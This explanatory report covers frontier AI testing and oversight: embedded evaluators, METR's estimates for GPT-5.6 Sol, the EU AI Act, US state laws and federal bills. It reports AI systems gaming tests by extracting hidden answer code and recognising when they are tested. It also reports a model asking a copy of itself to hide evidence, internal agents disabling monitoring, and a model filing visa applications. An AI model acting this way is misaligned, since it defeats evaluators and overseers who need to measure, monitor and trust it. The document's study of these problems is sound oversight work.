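METR's team may also be too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but their silence about everything else should not count as approval.

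### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access" too. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November gives them less access than that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages.

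Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed terms. It says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Ordinary pre-release tests address only whether the behaviour can be provoked.

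If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer worried about a manager's decision therefore can't raise it with Apollo in confidence. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but a request made through the company doesn't help someone who wants to stay anonymous.

Apollo will publish two reports. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how redactions weaken its conclusions. These rights are valuable because they at least let readers see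 where evidence is missing.

METR will set its own priorities when it studies OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire's analysis of models in training is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It may well make the models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to an audit.

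OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they will do, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He is right that it falls short, because an employee can normally talk to a colleague without asking the company first.

### Secrecy and the right to publish

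Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic became more flexible within days. It told Reuters that the description did not accurately characterise all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

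The companies legitimately worry about trade secrets, particularly when an evaluator also works for a rival. METR keeps its embedded team at Anthropic separate, so even METR researchers on other projects with the company cannot see the team's work. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

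The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Details of how a company trained a model might help a competitor copy it and also explain why the model learned to deceive. If the company alone decides what to redact, it can hide evidence of danger by calling it a trade secret. The right to challenge redactions publicly makes that harder, although an outsider still can't judge who is right without seeing the missing passage.

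In September more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking that evaluators have, at minimum, independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The Accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator but does not settle any of these points.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR mainly measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, so a model with an 11-hour horizon might do the work in far less than 11 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimated its time horizon from the results.

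The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
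| Removed from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each method can be defended. A model that cheats hasn't solved the problem, so METR normally counts the attempt as a failure. But the model might have been able to solve the problem without cheating, in which case the 11.3-hour estimate is too low. Removing the attempts avoids guessing, but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The resulting interval is so wide that its upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with coding skill when it may only have been good at finding loopholes.

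Suppose a company's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold on METR's standard method and above it on the other two. The company could cite METR's 11.3-hour estimate to justify releasing the model without those safeguards, and a critic could cite METR's 71-hour estimate to accuse it of breaking its promise.

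Choosing the scoring method in advance would stop the company from picking the score it prefers afterwards, but it would not ensure that the score is accurate. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so it could avoid the extra safeguards because it is less trustworthy. Using the highest estimate would prevent that, but it could impose safeguards on a model whose abilities did not justify them.

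METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. This judgment seems sensible, but it depends partly on the developer's own results and on expert opinion, which are hard to write into a release rule.

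Such measurements are imprecise even without a dispute over cheating. METR had earlier estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A four-hour threshold would have fallen well within that range.

### When a model recognises a test

Safety tests are useful only if the model behaves similarly in real use. A model that recognises a test may follow its rules more closely than usual. This could happen without any intent on the model's part, if training rewarded careful behaviour in situations that look like tests.

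Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2% of real jobs, recognises nine tests in ten, and never breaks its rules in a test it recognises. In 1,000 tests, it treats only 100 as real and breaks its rules in about two. The tester would report a rate of 0.2% and expect 2,000 violations in a million real jobs, when the actual number would be 20,000. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be ten times too low.

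Anthropic found signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a conversation as artificial in about 13% of automated test scenarios, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*, a Greek report based on the Guardian's coverage. In one conversation, the model told its testers that it thought they were testing it. The true rate could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Recognition also doesn't always change behaviour, so the 13% figure cannot be used to correct a test score.

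Anthropic responded that tests should look more like ordinary use. That helps, but testers can't safely make every scenario real. For example, they shouldn't give a model a working bank account that it could empty.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour. It would be more worried if a future model appeared much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR argued that outsiders could not determine whether it had with a standard test before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

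Embedded evaluators can look at real use as well as tests. If a model behaves well in tests but badly in the company's own coding work, they may find the difference in the records. They can also compare versions saved during training and examine the model's internals for signs that it recognises tests. None of these methods is conclusive, especially if the model can tamper with the records or has learned to keep its reasons out of its written reasoning.

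### Money, access and personal ties

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) warns about financial incentives in private evaluation and notes that results can be biased even when evaluators act in good faith.

METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest. According to its *Featured Research*, it does not accept payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free credits to use them. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive without any one developer's credits.

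But it could not do the same work without developers' cooperation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The investigators of the Hugging Face attack gave unusually direct evidence of this when they said that OpenAI's feedback had led them to edit their report's structure, emphasis and tone. They said the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future accidents had also influenced what they wrote and redacted. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

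The investigators' concern about future access was reasonable, since a very harsh report might have meant no investigation next time. But the public got a report written partly with that access in mind. An investigator with a legal right to return would have had less reason to soften the tone.

Goodfire has a different possible conflict. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, but it is still awkward for a company to assess a customer that recently wanted to buy it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the programme's rules, which cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

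There are also personal connections in a field where many people have worked together. In 2022 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive. The grants were made before METR became independent and are not evidence that it favours Anthropic, but readers should know about the connection, just as they should if an accounting firm had similar ties to a client.

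METR wrote that its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation should not be seen as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. It also said that they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that METR had changed none of its conclusions. METR defended the arrangement as a way to develop testing methods without the friction of formal oversight. That is a good argument for a pilot, but it is less convincing when companies or governments cite the results as proof that somebody is supervising the industry.

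### Problems a law could fix, and one it could not

Most weaknesses in these arrangements arise because the developer can set the terms. A law could require the developer to give testers a version of the model without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning, and incident records. It could guarantee testers a minimum number of weeks and prevent the developer from vetoing their conclusions. It could also have someone else choose and pay the testers, and let a regulator delay a release until they finish. Amodei has himself proposed making testing, auditing and embedded evaluators part of federal law.

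Evaluators' independence would be harder to guarantee than their access. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for developers or would like to. A law could make evaluators disclose their ties to developers and wait before moving between the two kinds of work, but excluding everyone with ties would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

A law could not make an immature measurement reliable. Even with unlimited access and no need for OpenAI's approval, METR would have had to decide how to treat GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and a regulator would have faced the same three estimates. The regulator could have ordered more tests and demanded harder tasks with fewer loopholes, but someone would still have had to design those tasks, and the next model might have recognised them as tests.

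## What do binding laws require that pledges do not?

The European Union requires developers to test their most capable models, and its regulator can inspect a model, demand changes and take it off the market. American state laws require much less. In California, New York and Illinois, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious accidents, but the developer decides which tests to run and which results would stop a release. These laws still have penalties and reporting deadlines that the Accord lacks, and Illinois will add a yearly outside audit in 2028.

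### The European duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires testing of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which is roughly the Act's term for frontier models. A company that puts such a model on the European market must evaluate it with standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and keep a record of those attempts. The company must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

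A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's computing threshold, or of learning that it will reach it, so the Commission can find out about a model while the company is still training it. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent, so a developer doesn't automatically avoid them by training with less computing power.

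These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The Commission can now demand a company's documents. If those aren't enough, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that breaks its duties under the Act, supplies false information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it the preliminary findings and a chance to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

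The EU AI Act does not require companies to publish their test results. The European public therefore learns less from a company than Californians are entitled to, even though European officials may learn far more about a model than California officials do.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify what an adequate evaluation looks like. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes this in more detail. Signing the Code is optional. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign have to show this some other way. When the Code opened for signature, Meta declined and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but Article 55 applies to both companies anyway.

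Under the safety chapter, a company always has to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It writes a framework that sets its own risk levels and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It also sends the AI Office a report on each model, ordinarily by the time it puts the model on the market.

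Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, since the company still sets the thresholds and makes the first judgment. But it now has to explain that judgment to an authority that can disagree and test the model.

The Code also calls for outside evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one the company has already assessed, or the company looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception could matter a lot, because few people can evaluate a frontier model.

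### One template for three states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to adopt the same core template.

New York weakened its law before it took effect. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no such ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

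Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

All three laws concern "catastrophic risk" and define it in the same way. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

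- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The supervision condition excludes a lot of hacking. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a bank, a human is supervising it, so the attack may fall outside the definition however much damage it does. The laws set no such condition for help with weapons.

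Each framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds, uses outside assessors, and manages the risks of models it uses internally. California asks a company to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, and New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. None of the states requires a particular test or passing mark.

California's legislature wrote in the bill that it wanted the law because some companies' voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient.

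All three states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. A company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike ordinary consumer law, the ban clearly covers a false claim about biological testing even if no subscriber read it.

A company can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator may be able to obtain the redacted passages later.

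New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licence, but the statement only covers details such as names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York's addition of a rule-making power may be more important. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can consider further reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature, so the law could become stricter over time.

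### Protection for employees who speak up

The Accord does not protect whistleblowers. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, forbids a frontier developer from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

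The rules on proof are unusually favourable to employees. Once an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. If the employee wins, a court can also make the company pay their legal fees.

These rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who finds a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Outside evaluators aren't employees, so the statute doesn't protect them from losing access after a critical report.

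Illinois copied California's anonymous reporting channel and its ban on retaliation, but not its rules on proof and legal fees. New York's AI law has no whistleblower section.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. According to Wilson Sonsini, no American state had required this in an AI law before.

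The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits can protect secrets, but they would make a long technical investigation awkward.

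The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any material departures from it, and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Accord's auditors have no such duty to the public.

The audit covers compliance, so the auditor doesn't have to test the model. Suppose a company's framework requires one weak cyberattack test, and the company runs it and records the result correctly. The auditor could find that the company complied and still know little about how well the model can hack. The assessment of internal controls may expose bad management, but it can't replace a better test.

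The state may not see the whole report either. The law gives the attorney general and the emergency management agency a redacted copy, and access on request is also "with redactions". But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from the public-records law, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

### California's approved auditors

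California decided to approve auditors but not to require developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with recognised expertise in AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. They can accept market-rate fees from those companies, but not fees that depend on their findings. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing them. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly doesn't require a developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

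AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to the technology publication CIO Dive.

A developer might still pay for an audit to help it in court. Under SB 813, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence if somebody sues over harm, but it doesn't decide the case. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. That would have made certification much more valuable to companies, but it would also have greatly increased the danger to the public from a lax certifier.

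The two states' laws could eventually support each other. Illinois requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, but there is little agreement yet on how to audit a frontier developer. California's criteria could help, but they are due the day Illinois's audit requirement takes effect, so the first Illinois auditors may have to start without them.

### The Accord beside the laws

The table shows the state laws as they will stand once all their provisions are in force. It omits SB 813 and AB 1405 because they impose no testing duty on developers.

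| | Accord | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Promise to monitor capabilities and alignment | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Follow own framework; no set test | As California | As California, plus a yearly compliance audit |
| Who chooses the tester? | Company | Company; the Commission can run or commission its own tests | Company | Company | Company, under independence rules for the auditor |
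| Publication | None promised | No duty to publish test results | Framework; summary of risk assessments by release | As California | As California, plus a redacted audit report |
| Incident reporting | Not in the text | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As New York |
| Whistleblowers | No protection | EU whistleblower directive applies | Protection for safety staff | No section on them | Protection for safety staff, without California's rules on proof |
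| Power to stop a model | Company | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | None for the state | None based on danger | None based on danger |
| Maximum penalty | None announced | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York |

### Three days before release

Suppose Heron's maker has signed both the Accord and the European Code, and plans to release Heron worldwide on Friday 12 March 2027. The company's framework has a cyber threshold, which says that if a model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, the company will not release it until safeguards prevent customers from using that ability. On the Tuesday before the release date, Heron breaks into a test network.

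The Accord would require very little. The internal team should check that the company's controls work, and the board committee may hear the result if it has begun to meet. But the Accord sets no threshold at which the company must stop a release, and it doesn't require the company to tell anyone outside. If the managers release Heron on Friday, they risk bad publicity and perhaps a deception suit.

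In the EU, the company must reduce the risk, and under the Code it can't put Heron on the market until it judges that risk acceptable. Its report to the AI Office must describe the test and the company's reasoning. The result alone is probably not a "serious incident", since nobody has been harmed. The company needs no permit, so it could declare a hastily built filter adequate and launch on Friday. The Commission could then demand documents, test Heron, request stronger safeguards, fine the company and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. These steps would probably come after customers had started using the model. The company could also postpone the European launch and release Heron everywhere else.

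California requires the company to obey its own framework, so the company has to add safeguards or wait. It doesn't have to tell the state about the result before launch, because crossing a threshold in a test is not by itself a critical safety incident. If it has assessed the risks of using Heron internally, it must send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, but perhaps not for three months. By the time of release, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, with any redactions needed for security.

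If the company releases Heron without the safeguards, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 gives no official the power to withdraw the model. The attorney general could ask a court for an order under other laws, as he has done in the case against OpenAI, but by then anyone with an account could be using Heron.

The managers might try to change the rule instead. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a changed framework and a justification, so they could raise the threshold on Wednesday, release Heron on Friday, and publish both documents by 9 April. The statute doesn't forbid changing the rule in response to an inconvenient test. There is still some legal risk, because if the company claims on Friday to be following its framework while its website shows the old one, the attorney general could call the claim misleading.

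New York would treat the release much the same way. It could seek $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The statute does not require companies to report a crossed threshold, but the state's new office might have adopted a rule by then that does.

Illinois would have a weak case in March 2027, because the duty to follow a framework does not begin until 2028. If the same thing happened in March 2028, the attorney general could seek a penalty, and the auditor would have to describe the breach in the next annual report. The public might not learn of the breach until many months after the release.

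Now suppose Heron, running without supervision, causes $2 billion in damage to companies' computers in April. That would be a critical safety incident in all three states. The company would have to report it within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and within 15 days in California.

### An escape that may not be an incident

The state may never learn of much less destructive accidents. California law generally counts an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage.

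A fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". It doesn't require any injury. OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face showed unauthorised hacking but not deception of this kind. OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring seems to fit the category better. Even then, the company would be the first to judge whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

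Outsiders can't easily find out how companies interpret these words, because incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the information will be anonymous and aggregated.

The European Code handles this kind of accident better because it directs companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one has been hurt. There may still be an argument over whether an experimental model is covered, since the Act mainly concerns models on the EU market.

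The White House's informal demand in October was broader in one respect than the duty under California's SB 53. It came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications, which would almost certainly not qualify as a critical safety incident under that law. But a company that ignores the White House breaks no statute, while one that conceals a reportable incident in California can face a penalty.

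California and New York can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own incident-reporting rules if it is at least substantially equivalent. A company that chooses this option violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. Federal guidance that is not binding on its own could therefore become enforceable under state law. Illinois has a similar arrangement but also requires the federal document to provide for equivalent audits.

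### Small developers, small fines and short records

The state laws' requirements depend on a company's revenue as well as its model. A start-up that had raised $5 billion, trained a model above the computing threshold, and sold nothing would count as a frontier developer but not as a large one. It would have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about its model, such as the intended uses. But it would not need a safety framework or have to publish risk assessments, even if its model were as dangerous as Heron.

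The main penalty clauses in all three states also apply only to large developers, so they set no fine if the start-up fails to report an accident, although other laws might apply. Legislators had a reason to spare small companies, because paperwork that is easy for Google could take up much of a small team's time. But revenue is a poor measure of danger in an industry where investors put billions into companies that don't yet have a product.

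For the largest developers, the fines are too small to matter much. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million, California's maximum penalty, about every 26 minutes. It might accept that fine to launch on time, particularly if a rival planned a release the same week. The threat of publicity, private lawsuits or a court order is probably a stronger deterrent.

The EU's maximum fine is far larger, but 3% of annual turnover is still only about 11 days' revenue. If money were the only consideration, a company that expected a long delay to cost more than that might risk the fine. The Commission's power to remove the model makes that risk much greater, because the company could lose the European market as well as pay the fine.

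It is too early to judge how well any of these laws work. In early December 2026, the Commission's enforcement powers were four months old, California's SB 53 was less than a year old, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. California's November suit against OpenAI relies on older laws, probably because the attorney general wants a court order and SB 53 allows only a modest fine.

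Enforcement also depends on a few officials. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties in California and Illinois, and New York's law gives the public no right to sue over a violation. An attorney general with other priorities, or without staff who understand model evaluations, could leave a clear breach unpunished.

### China and Britain

Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. They must also register the service's algorithm. These rules give Chinese authorities more control over a launch than any Western regulator has.

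However, the assessment mostly covers different dangers. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, including discrimination, infringement of personal rights and content that violates "core socialist values". Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. They also check that it refuses questions it should not answer. Heron could pass by avoiding politically sensitive answers and still be able to break into a company's network. The rules also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they would not cover most accidents during internal testing.

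Britain has the opposite arrangement, with a capable government tester but no frontier AI law. In July 2024 the government said it would seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not enacted any. UK AISI still needs companies' agreement to examine their models. If Heron crossed its cyber threshold three days before a British launch, no AI statute would require its maker to tell the institute or postpone the release. General laws on data protection, computer misuse and negligence would still apply, but mostly after something had gone wrong.

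## Why is there no federal testing law in the United States?

Congress has never passed a testing law. The only general federal requirement to report on AI tests came from an executive order, which the next president cancelled on his first day in office. Members of both parties proposed mandatory testing or audits in 2025 and 2026, but President Trump opposed new rules, and the legislators who wanted them disagreed about how strict a federal law should be and whether it should override state laws.

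### From a reporting duty to an attack on state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about it and share the results of any safety tests they ran, but it did not require anyone to run tests. A company could comply by reporting the results of weak tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president some power to demand information from industry. The reporting requirement ended after Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

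Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept a federal role in testing but did not require developers to hand over their models. According to Tom's Hardware, the plan directed CAISI to lead assessments of models for national security risks, and regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law.

Some Republicans also wanted federal preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it.

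In December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order aimed at blocking state AI rules. He said a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry, KSL reports. A president can't repeal a state law, so his administration has to persuade Congress to override it or a court to strike it down. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law concerns discrimination by algorithms, so winning the case might have little effect on the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

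### What became of the mandatory review order

The mandatory review that newspapers reported in early May 2026 became a voluntary one within weeks. On 20 May, CNN's *Trump could sign AI executive order as soon as Thursday* (Gold, 2026) reported that the planned order would ask companies to share advanced models before launch. One version gave the government 90 days with each model, while some companies preferred about 14. OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing the order with the White House.

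Trump refused to sign it on 21 May. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Geo News, *Trump's AI oversight executive order explained*, 2026). On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the 90 days to 30.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, confirms that the 30 days come before "trusted partners" get the model, which could be weeks before its public release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) instead puts the 30 days before a public release.

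The order leaves important choices to officials. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, decides which models have enough cyber ability to be covered. *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, an analysis by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. CBS News reports that companies and the government don't have to publish a review's results or disclose that it happened. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because Sam Altman mentioned it.

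### The bill that Ted Cruz blocked

On 29 September, the day Trump and six companies signed the Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had introduced it with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The bill reportedly would have required reviews of advanced models.

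Warner requested unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if nobody objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (cited in Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate could still have taken up the bill through the ordinary process of committee work, debate and a vote, so Cruz's objection doesn't show that most senators opposed it. A senator who requests unanimous consent for a disputed bill often expects to fail and wants an opponent to object in public.

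Cruz was negotiating a different AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar at the time, which may help explain his objection. He told Semafor that he wanted to move forward but that the two sides did not yet agree. As chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, he had considerable control over which AI bills advanced.

Warner's blocked bill is separate from one he introduced in July, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). The July bill would give the NSA access to models before release and create systems for tracking AI incidents.

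Two weeks before Cruz's objection, a Republican bill had failed through the same procedure. The bill, from John Kennedy of Louisiana, would have required a company-controlled "kill switch" in advanced models. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology before imposing a broad requirement, and asked whether the bill would cover search engines or software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the danger. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy rejected this as another delay. Paul had a good point about the bill's breadth, but Congress could have addressed it by limiting the requirement to frontier models.

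### Five ways to write a federal law

Other proposals differ on who would examine a model and what the government could do afterwards. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describe the oldest of the five bills below. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises Warner's July bill, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) covers the FRONTIER Act. The table's entry on the Cruz and Klobuchar draft relies on Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which cites Reuters. Its entry on the proposed ban relies on the Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

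| Proposal | Main backers | What developers would have to do | Government power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Submit models above a computing threshold to the Energy Department for testing before release | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Secure A.I. Development Act, July 2026 | Mark Warner (Democrat) | Register models and give the NSA their weights at least 21 days before release | Fines of at least $100,000 a day |
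| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Undergo independent audits and assessments, depending on the company's revenue and resources | Suspend or restrict development in case of "imminent catastrophic risk"; civil or criminal penalties |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Ted Cruz and John Thune (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Meet a duty of care | Block unsafe models; override state AI laws |
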